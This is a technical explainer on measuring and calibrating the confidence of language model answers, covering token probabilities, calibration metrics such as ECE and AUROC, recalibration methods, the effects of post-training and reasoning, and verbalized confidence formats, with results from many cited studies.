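# Estimating the Uncertainty of Foundation Model Answers from Their Words and by Selecting among Candidates

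## What a confidence score is and how it is tested

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The most familiar ones are large language models, which take in text and produce text. People now ask them about medicine, law and nearly everything else, but their answers are fluent whether or not they are right. Uncertainty estimation tries to give each answer a confidence score, a number that should rise with the chance that the answer is correct. Uncertainty is high when confidence is low. A good score helps a user decide which answers to rely on and which to check.

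In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) describe two hypothetical models that are both right 90% of the time. Users can identify the wrong 10% only if the model's confidence tracks its errors. They also reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine give results on dozens of benchmarks, but none gives a figure for how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Most of what is known about this therefore comes from research papers.

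### Why the same question gets different answers

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "So long and thanks for", the model in the book's example assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces an end marker, without checking facts at any step.

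Greedy decoding picks the most probable token every time. It tends to give generic, repetitive text, so most systems instead sample the next token at random according to the probabilities, and "all" comes up about 44 times in 100. Once two runs have drawn different tokens, the model is continuing two different texts, and the answers can end up very different.

A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. The network first produces a raw score $u_i$ for each token, and the software turns these scores into probabilities after dividing them by the temperature $\tau$:

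$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. A temperature of 10 brings the probabilities of the four tokens to between 0.23 and 0.27. Temperature therefore affects any score that counts how often repeated answers agree, because at a low enough temperature they will nearly always agree, whether or not they are right.

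Even greedy decoding does not guarantee the same answer twice. Gond, Kamath and colleagues, in *LLM-42*, attribute the variation to rounding. Because computers round, adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total, and the order can change with the number of requests that a server handles together. The effect is worst in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before the answer. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a tiny rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the chain.

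### Where a score can come from

Suppose someone asks a model for the longest river in Scotland, and it answers "the Tay", which is correct. A confidence score for this answer could come from the token probabilities. If the model gave "Tay" a probability of 0.7 and "Spey" 0.2, the confidence is 0.7. For a longer answer, the software multiplies the probabilities of all its tokens, which gives the sequence likelihood. The score could also come from the words of the response, if the model writes "probably the Tay" or "the Tay, 80% sure". Or it could come from selection among candidates. If someone asks the question ten times and the model answers "the Tay" eight times and "the Spey" twice, the Tay has a score of 0.8. Another way to select is to give the model a list containing the Tay, the Spey and the Clyde and measure how strongly it favours one.

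A model's token probabilities and its stated confidence need not agree. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that either can be trustworthy when the other is not. Users and programs that act on the model's output can read the stated confidence in the text, but they can see the token probabilities only if the provider exposes them.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines confidence as a property of a single answer, and uncertainty as how widely the model's possible answers to a question spread. In the two runs out of ten that produce "the Spey", the spread over rivers is the same as in the other eight, but that answer should score 0.2. Many papers use the two words interchangeably.

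*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), sorts methods for estimating uncertainty into four groups: calibration, word-based, selection and distribution-free. Calibration methods adjust a numerical score until it matches the observed accuracy. Word-based methods have the model express its doubt in its own text. Selection methods, as the survey defines them, pick out the questions that are hard for a model, so that the system can decline to answer them or ask for more information. Distribution-free methods, such as conformal prediction, use labelled examples to put a statistical limit on the error rate.

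The word also has another sense. In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) have a model select the best of several candidate answers to a single question. Both senses are relevant here, and a system can do one after the other. Ren and colleagues pick the best answer to each question, rank the questions by those answers' scores and withhold the lowest-scoring answers. Choosing between the Tay and the Spey only requires scores that are comparable within one question. The scores must also be comparable across questions, which is harder, if the system is to decide that the river question is safe to answer and a question about drug doses is not.

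### Calibration and ranking

Confidence scores are calibrated if, at every level of confidence, they match the fraction of answers that are correct. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong.

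Ranking is a separate matter. A score ranks well if right answers get higher numbers than wrong ones, whatever the numbers are.

An example with ten answers, six right and four wrong, is enough to show the difference between the two. Scorer A gives 0.9 to five answers and 0.6 to the other five, and three answers in each group are right. Scorer B gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.95 to every wrong one.

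The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more. In the notation of Guo and colleagues, with $n$ answers and $M$ bins $B_m$ of equal width,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

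With ten bins, Scorer A's answers fall into two, with half in each. Accuracy is 0.6 in both bins, so the gap is 0.3 for answers with confidence 0.9 and zero for those with confidence 0.6. The ECE is therefore half of 0.3, or 0.15. Scorer B's answers all fall into the top bin, where the average confidence is 0.974 and the accuracy is 0.6, so its ECE is 0.374.

For ranking, the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Under Scorer A, the bet wins on 6 pairs, loses on 6 and ties on 12, so AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Under Scorer B, it wins on all 24, so AUROC is 1.

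Scorer B therefore separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, despite its worse calibration. This makes it the better choice for deciding which answers to send to a human checker. Its scores are misleading as probabilities, however, because it gives 95% confidence to four answers that are all wrong. Scorer A's average confidence of 0.75 is closer to the true accuracy of 0.6, so it gives a less misleading idea of how many answers will fail, but it doesn't show which ones.

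Scorer B is also much easier to repair. An operator with some labeled answers can map 0.99 to 1 and 0.95 to 0 without changing the order of the answers. The same repair on Scorer A changes the score of all ten answers from 0.9 to 0.6. Scorer A then has an ECE of exactly zero, but its scores are useless for telling one answer from another. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this degenerate case as a reason to report ECE and AUROC together.

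A third measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better.

| Scorer | ECE (ten bins) | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.285 |
| B | 0.374 | 1 | 0.361 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.240 |

The uninformative scorer, A, wins on the Brier score because that score combines calibration and ranking. A standard identity, the Murphy decomposition, separates the two. The Brier score equals a calibration penalty, minus a term called resolution, plus a constant that depends only on overall accuracy (here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24). Resolution measures how far the accuracy at each level of confidence departs from the overall accuracy. Scorer A has a calibration penalty of 0.045 and a resolution of zero. Scorer B has the maximum resolution, 0.24, but its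 inflated confidence scores give it a penalty of 0.361. After the repair, its penalty would be zero, and so would its Brier score.

Real signals show the same pattern. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, agreement among samples and a signal read from inside the model. Its preregistered prediction that agreement would be the best calibrated did not hold. The ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037 respectively, too close to tell apart, and each came from a different set of questions, so small differences between them mean little. The main result, which the ECEs do not show, was that agreement had more than double the resolution of stated confidence.

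Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the scores are binned. Using twenty bins instead of ten would separate Scorer B's two values and raise its ECE from 0.374 to 0.386. The change is small here, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that papers rarely justify their choice of bins.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ranking matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense think ranking is less useful in deployment because it ignores whether the numbers themselves are meaningful. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC on the grounds that stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and that agreement among a handful of samples can take only a few values. The ten answers support ranking, at least where labelled examples are available, because an operator can fix a scale but cannot add information that the score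 never had. The case for calibration is stronger when there are no labels or when a reader takes "95%" at face value. Some recent work, such as *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), reports ECE, AUROC, the Brier score and accuracy together.

A system that may decline to answer is also measured by its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its risk, the error rate among those answers. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes such a system by its risk-coverage curve, which plots risk against coverage. If the system in the example answers everything, coverage is 100% and risk is 40%. With Scorer B and a cut-off of 0.97, coverage falls to 60% and risk falls to zero. With Scorer A and a cut-off of 0.7, coverage falls to 50% but risk stays at 40%.

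The area under this curve, AURC, summarizes it in one number. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) defines AURC as the average error as answers are added from most to least confident. Scorer B gets about 0.11 and Scorer A 0.4, if ties are broken at random. Even a perfect ranking does not reach zero, because the four wrong answers are eventually included. AURC therefore reflects the model's accuracy as well as its confidence, so comparing AURCs between a strong model and a weak one can mislead.

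### What counts as right

Every measure so far requires judging whether each answer is correct. This is harder for ordinary questions than for multiple-choice tests, mathematics problems with a known result, or programs that come with tests.

Some questions have several correct answers. A model that knows both main factions in the English Civil War may name a different one each time it is asked for one, and be right every time. A model that knows neither may vary just as much because it is guessing. Spread-out probabilities and disagreeing samples look the same in both cases, although only the guessing model should look the answer up or abstain. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured the effect with 539 questions, each in a version with one correct answer and a version with several. It tested 16 methods on five models and scored how well each method picked out the answers to reject, with 1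 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one. On average over the models, all 16 did worse when several answers were valid. The method that did best on single-answer questions fell from 0.644 to 0.392, and stated confidence fell from 0.611 to 0.262. The five models were GPT-4.1 and older open models, but a smaller test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same decline.

Other questions have one answer that can be worded in many ways. "The River Tay" and "It's the Tay, at about 120 miles" are both right, but neither exactly matches an answer key that reads "Tay". Researchers grade such answers by counting the words they share with a reference answer, by comparing numerical representations of the two texts, or by asking another language model to judge. The choice of grading method can change which confidence method scores best. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language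 Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested eight confidence methods on four models and four datasets. They compared seven grading methods, keeping everything else the same, and found that the ranking of the confidence methods changed with the grading method.

The cause was largely answer length. Sequence likelihood shrinks as an answer grows, because it is a product of numbers below 1, and a common word-overlap grader also marks long answers down. These two errors are correlated, so the method looks better than it is. A dummy score that measured only answer length was competitive under graders of this sort but came last when a language model judged the answers. Random grading mistakes are much less harmful, since they pull every AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method.

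Santilli and colleagues also had four people label each of 450 answers, and the language-model judges agreed with them best. They recommend using such judges and checking them against human labels on every new task. This check is worthwhile because judges vary widely in accuracy. The judge that Ren and colleagues used for short factual answers predicts human verdicts with 90 to 95% accuracy, while the one they used for summaries is 71% accurate. Using one model both to produce the confidence score and to grade the answers is also risky, because the model may well repeat the same mistake in both roles, making the score look better than it is.

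## Confidence from token probabilities

Word-based and selection-based methods compete with an older approach that uses the token probabilities the model has already produced. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the sequence likelihood is

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The length-normalized version offsets the penalty on long answers by taking the $n$th root, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

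$$P_{\text{norm}}(y \mid x) = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}) \right)^{1/n}$$

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia in one word. It writes "Canberra", a single token with a probability of 0.8. Asked for a sentence instead, it writes "The capital is Canberra", whose four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8. The sentence has a sequence likelihood of 0.342, less than half that of the single word, though both replies give the same answer. Its length-normalized score is 0.765, much closer to the single word's 0.8.

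Normalization can hide uncertainty about the token that matters most. Suppose that in a twenty-token sentence the only token that matters, a name, has a probability of 0.1 and the other nineteen each have 0.95. The normalized score is 0.85, higher than the score for "Canberra", because the nineteen likely tokens raise the average.

### One letter or many wordings

Neither problem comes up when the answer is a single letter or label. In a multiple-choice test, each possible answer is one token, so dividing the probabilities of A, B, C and D by their sum gives the model's probability for each answer. Much of the research uses such tests, especially MMLU, which has four-option questions from 57 subjects. The scores can be good in this setting. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) starts from the observation that models' predicted probabilities align well with correctness.

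When a model answers in free text, the probability of an answer is spread over all the ways of wording it. A model might assign 0.3 to "Canberra", 0.25 to "It's Canberra", 0.25 to "The capital is Canberra" and 0.2 to "Sydney". The right city gets 0.8 in total, but its most likely wording gets only 0.3. Similarly, the 0.5 on "The" in the earlier example reflected uncertainty about how to begin the sentence, not about the city. Adding up the probabilities of every wording would solve the problem, but a long answer has far too many wordings. Semantic entropy is a method that instead samples answers, groups them by meaning and estimates how the probability is spread over those meanings.

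### Recalibration on labelled answers

Several standard methods use labelled answers to correct the scale of a score. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for image and text classifiers, applies the temperature formula from the previous section after the model has chosen its answer. It uses a temperature fitted to the labelled answers. A fitted temperature above 1 means the model was overconfident. At a temperature of 2, for instance, a probability of 0.98 in a two-way choice becomes 0.875.

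Platt scaling fits a slope and an offset to the score's log-odds. Isotonic regression assumes no particular formula and fits the non-decreasing step function that best matches the data.

None of this helps much with ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and a strictly increasing correction preserves that order, so it cannot change AUROC.

Two of these corrections do not quite meet that condition. Isotonic regression gives some different scores the same value, and these ties can move AUROC slightly up or down. Temperature scaling keeps the order of the options within a question, but with more than two options it can reorder answers to different questions. Suppose one question has probabilities of 0.70, 0.30, 0 and 0, and another has 0.76, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08. At a temperature of 2, the top scores become about 0.60 and 0.51, so the first answer now ranks above the second.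 Such changes are side effects, since a single fitted temperature contains no information about which of two answers is right.

In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested these corrections on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three sets of mathematical word problems (GSM8K, SVAMP and the harder GSMHard). The models wrote out their working and then a final number. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML as *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*.

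Llama 3.1 8B got 35% of GSMHard right, but the probabilities of its answer tokens averaged about 0.97, giving an ECE of 0.622. Isotonic regression cut the ECE to 0.064 and temperature scaling cut it to 0.091. The fitted temperatures were above 1 for every model and dataset, ranging from 1.67 to 4.48. Fifty labelled examples were often enough for a large improvement, and fewer sufficed on GSMHard. This makes sense because the corrections are learned from confident mistakes, and fifty random examples contain about two mistakes at 96% accuracy but more than thirty at 35%.

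A lower ECE can mean little. In one of their fits, with Qwen3 4B on SVAMP, Platt scaling of a self-evaluation score cut the ECE by 45%, but the fitted slope was negative, which reverses the ranking of the answers.

The corrections also transferred poorly between datasets and models. An isotonic fit from GSM8K lowered Llama's ECE on GSMHard by 0.209, but a fit from GSMHard raised its ECE on GSM8K by 0.189. Applying Qwen3 4B's GSM8K fit to Llama on the same dataset raised the ECE by 0.458, leaving it far higher than with no correction. Ma and colleagues advise matching the calibration data to the model and to the difficulty of the questions. An operator who replaces the model should therefore expect to label a new set of answers.

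### What post-training does to the probabilities

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a large body of text, which directly rewards calibration. If a model gives a probability of 0.9 to continuations that turn up 70% of the time, it can reduce its training loss by lowering that probability. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues found that base models were also well calibrated about the meanings of their answers to open-ended questions, with confidence measured from sampled answers. They argue from theory that this should happen on data like the training data, as long as the model can in effect predict from the question alone how its answers will be spread over meanings.

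Base models are awkward to use, so developers post-train them. Instruction tuning trains them further on example requests and responses. Preference training, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards responses that people like. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* points out that the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, although it does not rule it out.

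The best-known early evidence that post-training hurts calibration is OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it for the finding that this happens even when accuracy improves. Newer open models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. It used the probabilities of all four answer letters on MMLU questions to check the calibration of every option, including those the model did not choose.

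Most of the increase in ECE comes from the training rather than from the chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. The researchers ran each tuned model with and without the template. Average ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the tuned models without the template and 0.220 with it. Accuracy rose by nearly five percentage points in total. The increase in ECE varied a lot between models: ECE went from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B. In each family, the larger tuned model had a lower ECE than the smaller one.

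Instruction tuning, like reinforcement learning, can make a model overconfident. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found clear overconfidence on MMLU in instruction-tuned open models, whichever tuning dataset the developers had used. This is consistent with the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, which covers instruction tuning but predicts calibration only on data like the training data. Exam questions differ from most example conversations. Label smoothing trains the model to give the token in the training text a probability slightly below 1 and to spread the remainder over the other tokens. This reduced the calibration error with almost no effect on accuracy, but only a developer who trains the model can do it.

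### What written reasoning does to the final answer

Most recent models write out some reasoning before they answer, and this changes what the probability of the final token measures. Let $r$ be a chain of reasoning and $a$ an answer. The model's overall probability for the answer is a sum over every chain it might have written:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

The software measures only the last factor, $P(a \mid x, r)$, for the one chain the model wrote. Suppose 80% of a model's chains conclude that the capital is Canberra and 20% that it is Sydney. Once a chain has concluded "so it must be Sydney", the next token is almost certain to be "Sydney", so the score is about 0.99. A chain that concludes Canberra also scores about 0.99. Neither score reflects the 80/20 split, because each is calculated given a chain that has already been written.

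In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) measured the effect in models that take both images and text. They tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on four datasets, with and without a prompt to think step by step. They also tested a version of one model that its developer had trained to reason. For scores that needed repeated answers, they drew ten per question. Their main measure was the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The table gives this ratio for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, and on a pet-breed recognition task where reasoning is of little use.

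| Score | MathVista, no reasoning | MathVista, prompted | MathVista, reasoning-trained | Pets, no reasoning | Pets, prompted | Pets, reasoning-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| Length-normalized likelihood | 0.406 | 0.178 | −0.050 | 0.711 | 0.211 | 0.089 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 | 0.709 | 0.314 | 0.538 |
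| Vote share | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |
| *Accuracy of one answer* | *63.6%* | *70.4%* | *80.3%* | *79.3%* | *76.2%* | *77.2%* |

On MathVista, the reasoning-trained model was right far more often, but its sequence likelihood was useless for finding its mistakes. Vote share's ratio more than doubled. Welch and colleagues call vote share robust under reasoning, which fits three of the four datasets for this model. The exception is the pet photographs, where vote share lost about half its value but still beat sequence likelihood.

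Calibration showed the same pattern. Without reasoning, sequence likelihood had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the three scores in 13 of 16 model-dataset pairs. With reasoning, vote share had the lowest ECE in 13 of the 16.

To find the cause, the researchers took reasoning that Qwen3-VL-8B had written for general-knowledge questions about images, blanked out every mention of the model's final answer, and recomputed the probability of that answer. The rejection ratio for sequence likelihood rose from 0.141 to 0.475, nearly the 0.498 it had without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Accuracy can't explain the difference, because the answers were the same throughout. Nor can the length of the reasoning, because longer chains went with lower confidence. The test was harder to interpret on MathVista, where blanking out random tokens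 did a lot of harm, perhaps by breaking up the calculations.

The mathematics results are consistent with this. Qwen3 8B in thinking mode had error rates of 4.2%, 19.0% and 2.8% on the three datasets of Ma and colleagues, and the ECE of its answer-token scores was 0.042, 0.190 and 0.028. The ECE matches the error rate on each dataset because the model gave practically every final answer a probability of 1, whether it was right or wrong.

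Ma and colleagues averaged the token probabilities over the working as well as the answer, which gave a lower ECE than using the answer tokens alone in all fifteen pairings of a model with a dataset. The running averages for responses with right and wrong answers started out similar and then diverged. The geometric mean, which a few improbable tokens pull down further, did better than the ordinary average on GSMHard for all five models.

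However, the low ECEs make these scores look better than they are. The ordinary average for Llama 3.2 3B had an ECE of 0.068 on SVAMP, where the model got 82% right, and 0.636 on GSMHard, where it got 26% right. This pattern would be expected from a score that stays near 0.9 regardless of the questions, because such a score looks calibrated where accuracy happens to be close to 0.9.

On GSMHard, Monte Carlo dropout had the lowest ECE for all five models, between 0.028 and 0.188. It switches off random parts of the network, reruns the final answer tokens with the written reasoning held fixed, and measures how much the predictions vary. However, it needs about five passes, and the researchers tuned the dropout rate separately for each model and dataset, an advantage that the single-pass scores did not have.

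The wording of the reasoning may matter too. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They added "So, the answer is" to the end of each model's reasoning and read the probabilities of the options. ECE ranged from 0.191 to 0.415. AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60, so the probabilities barely separated right answers from wrong ones, even though token probabilities ought to do best on single-letter answers.

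The researchers then used regression to find which phrases in the reasoning were associated with high or low confidence. For a Qwen model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, "options hmm" and "answer wait let" were associated with higher confidence, although a human reader would take them for hesitation. "Really stuck" was associated with lower confidence, as one would expect. Phrases that predicted confidence were often only weakly related to accuracy.

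It is less certain whether the phrases cause the confidence. When Ozaki and colleagues told the models to avoid the five phrases most associated with high confidence, ECE fell in six of the seven models, which they take as evidence of a causal effect. But telling the models to use those phrases also lowered ECE in five of the seven, so some of the change may come from adding any instruction at all. In a more direct test, making the phrases less probable during generation lowered ECE in several models and mostly preserved accuracy. Banning the phrases outright did not help consistently and sometimes greatly reduced accuracy.

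### Which providers return token probabilities

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models because anyone who runs one can read all of its token probabilities. Commercial providers that return token probabilities usually give them as logarithms, called "logprobs".

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove logprobs from their requests unless they have set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have that setting, so developers cannot get token probabilities from them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it, but developers can get token probabilities from them only with reasoning turned off.

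Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models through software written for OpenAI's interface. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists both logprobs fields as "Ignored" and says that most unsupported fields produce no error. A program that requests token probabilities may therefore keep running without receiving them.

Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced logprobs for Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. A developer later complained in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests for logprobs from previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until that day and now failed. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug, and was told that it was intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". J_Kvt could still get them from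 the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

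## Asking the model for a number

Any model that writes text can also state how confident it is in an answer as a number, so stated confidence is available even when providers withhold token probabilities. The number applies to the answer's meaning, so probability isn't split between phrasings such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra". But the model produces "95%" the same way it produces "Canberra", by predicting tokens, which doesn't guarantee that 95% of the answers given that number are right.

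### Four ways to ask

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) includes prompts for the first three formats in the table. The wording for the fourth comes from *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025). The replies are made up.

| Format | Key wording | Possible reply about Scotland's longest river |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and number together | "Provide your best guess and the probability that it is correct" | The Tay, 0.9 |
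| Number in a second turn | "Provide the probability that your guess is correct" | 0.9 |
| Several guesses | "Provide your *k* best guesses and the probability that each is correct" | The Tay, 0.9; the Spey, 0.4 |
| Full distribution | "Always include 'None of the above' as a possible answer", with scores that "must sum to 1.0" | The Tay, 0.65; the Spey, 0.25; none of the above, 0.1 |

Asking for a number in a second turn keeps the request from influencing the answer. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) went further by putting the question and answer into a fresh chat and asking "How likely is the above answer to be correct?", on the theory that people spot other people's mistakes more easily than their own.

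The last two formats make the model consider alternatives. With several guesses, the software takes the one with the highest number as the answer, but the numbers need not add up to 1. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a model chose option I in a nine-option question about advertising rules. It gave option I 0.98 when asked for a single number. When asked for two guesses, it gave option I 0.95 and another option 0.35, a total of 1.3. When it had to write a full distribution, it gave option I only 0.60. For open-ended questions, the probability of "none of the above" covers every answer the model did not list.

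With long answers, the prompt also has to specify what the number means. Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks* that "80%" could mean an 80% chance that the whole answer is right, or certainty that 80% of it is right.

### Early results and later checks

Tian and colleagues were looking for a substitute for the probabilities of preference-trained models, which were often overconfident or unavailable. They tested five models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Stated numbers often had about half the ECE of their estimate of the model's own probabilities. For GPT-4, the ECEs were:

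| Source of the score | Trivia | Science | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the model's own probability | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| One guess with a number | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Four guesses with a number each | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

The finding was less general than the paper's title suggests. Claude 1's single stated number had a higher ECE than the estimate on two of the three datasets. Moving the request to a second turn nearly doubled GPT-3.5's ECE on trivia, from 0.068 to 0.131. The estimate was also crude. Most of these models did not return token probabilities, so the researchers compared stated confidence with the share of ten sampled answers to each question that gave the most common answer.

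Xiong and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion at about the same time. They asked five models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, to answer questions from eight datasets and state their confidence in each answer as a number. The datasets covered common sense, arithmetic, simple puzzles, law and ethics. ECE averaged 0.377 for GPT-3.5 and 0.180 for GPT-4, and their average AUROCs were only 0.551 and 0.627. Most of the stated confidences were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step on GSM8K lowered its ECE to 0.064, but only because the model stated 100% for every answer and was right 93.6% of the time.

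The two papers are compatible because they address different questions. Tian and colleagues asked whether stated confidence beats the alternative, and tested this mostly on recall of facts. Xiong and colleagues worked mostly on reasoning and asked whether stated confidence is good enough to rely on.

Stated confidence's advantage over token probabilities has not held up well. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) compares the several-guesses format with sequence likelihood on short factual answers. Across the six model and dataset pairings in the paper's main tables, sequence likelihood had the higher AUROC in all six and the lower ECE in five, though one of the five was nearly a tie. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the AUROCs were 0.800 for sequence likelihood and 0.632 for stated confidence. However,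 the comparison covers only short answers, which are the easiest case for sequence likelihood.

But considering alternatives has continued to help. Wang and colleagues compared three of the formats in November 2025. The table shows GPT-4.1's ECE on two medical exams (MedQA and the much harder MedXpertQA), a broad multiple-choice test (MMLU-Pro), questions that require combining facts (HotpotQA), and clinical diagnosis (MedCaseReasoning).

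| Format | MedQA | MMLU-Pro | HotpotQA | MedCaseReasoning | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and number | 0.053 | 0.172 | 0.290 | 0.263 | 0.564 |
| Two guesses | 0.041 | 0.092 | 0.206 | 0.165 | 0.402 |
| Full distribution | 0.073 | 0.045 | 0.170 | 0.030 | 0.290 |
| *Accuracy with the first format* | *93.6%* | *80.6%* | *67.9%* | *66.5%* | *41.7%* |

The full distribution did best on every test except the easiest. It also improved ranking, raising AUROC on MedXpertQA from 0.551 to 0.656. Replies are longer, since the model reasons about each candidate. A longer prompt with detailed advice on how to think about uncertainty did not give the same benefit, so the improvement seems to come from making the model divide the probability among the candidates.

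The format failed on olympiad mathematics, where asking the small model Qwen3 4B for a full distribution instead of a single number raised its ECE from 0.239 to 0.305 and lowered its accuracy from 73% to 67%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a chain of calculation leads to one result, so the model has no plausible alternatives to compare.

### Round numbers near the top of the scale

Newer models still have the habit that Xiong and colleagues noticed in 2023. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to state their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68.4% of its answers, and 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2's most common value was 95, which it stated for 42.1% of its answers, and 85% of those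 were right.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin call this bunching "saturation." It limits what an operator can do with the scores, even after recalibration. Someone who wants Gemini to answer only the safest third of the questions can't use the scores to choose among the two-thirds that all scored 100.

The scale in the prompt also affects how well the numbers separate right answers from wrong ones. Dai and Wang measured this with a ratio from signal detection theory, which is 0 if confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 if it carries as much as the model's task performance would allow. Replacing the 0–100 scale with 0–20 raised the ratio for every model, from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A 0–5 scale was too coarse and did worst. The gains are small, but changing the scale only requires editing the prompt.

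Other scales gave worse results. When the lowest permitted value was 60, the models stayed near 100 instead of using the whole range, and GPT-5.2's ratio fell to 0.69. On a scale of 0–73, 76.8% of its replies were still multiples of five, although only a fifth of the whole numbers on that scale are. On a scale of 3–38, 18.3% of Gemini's numbers were clearly outside the range. The models seem to be choosing familiar numbers more than converting a measure of their confidence to the scale they are given.

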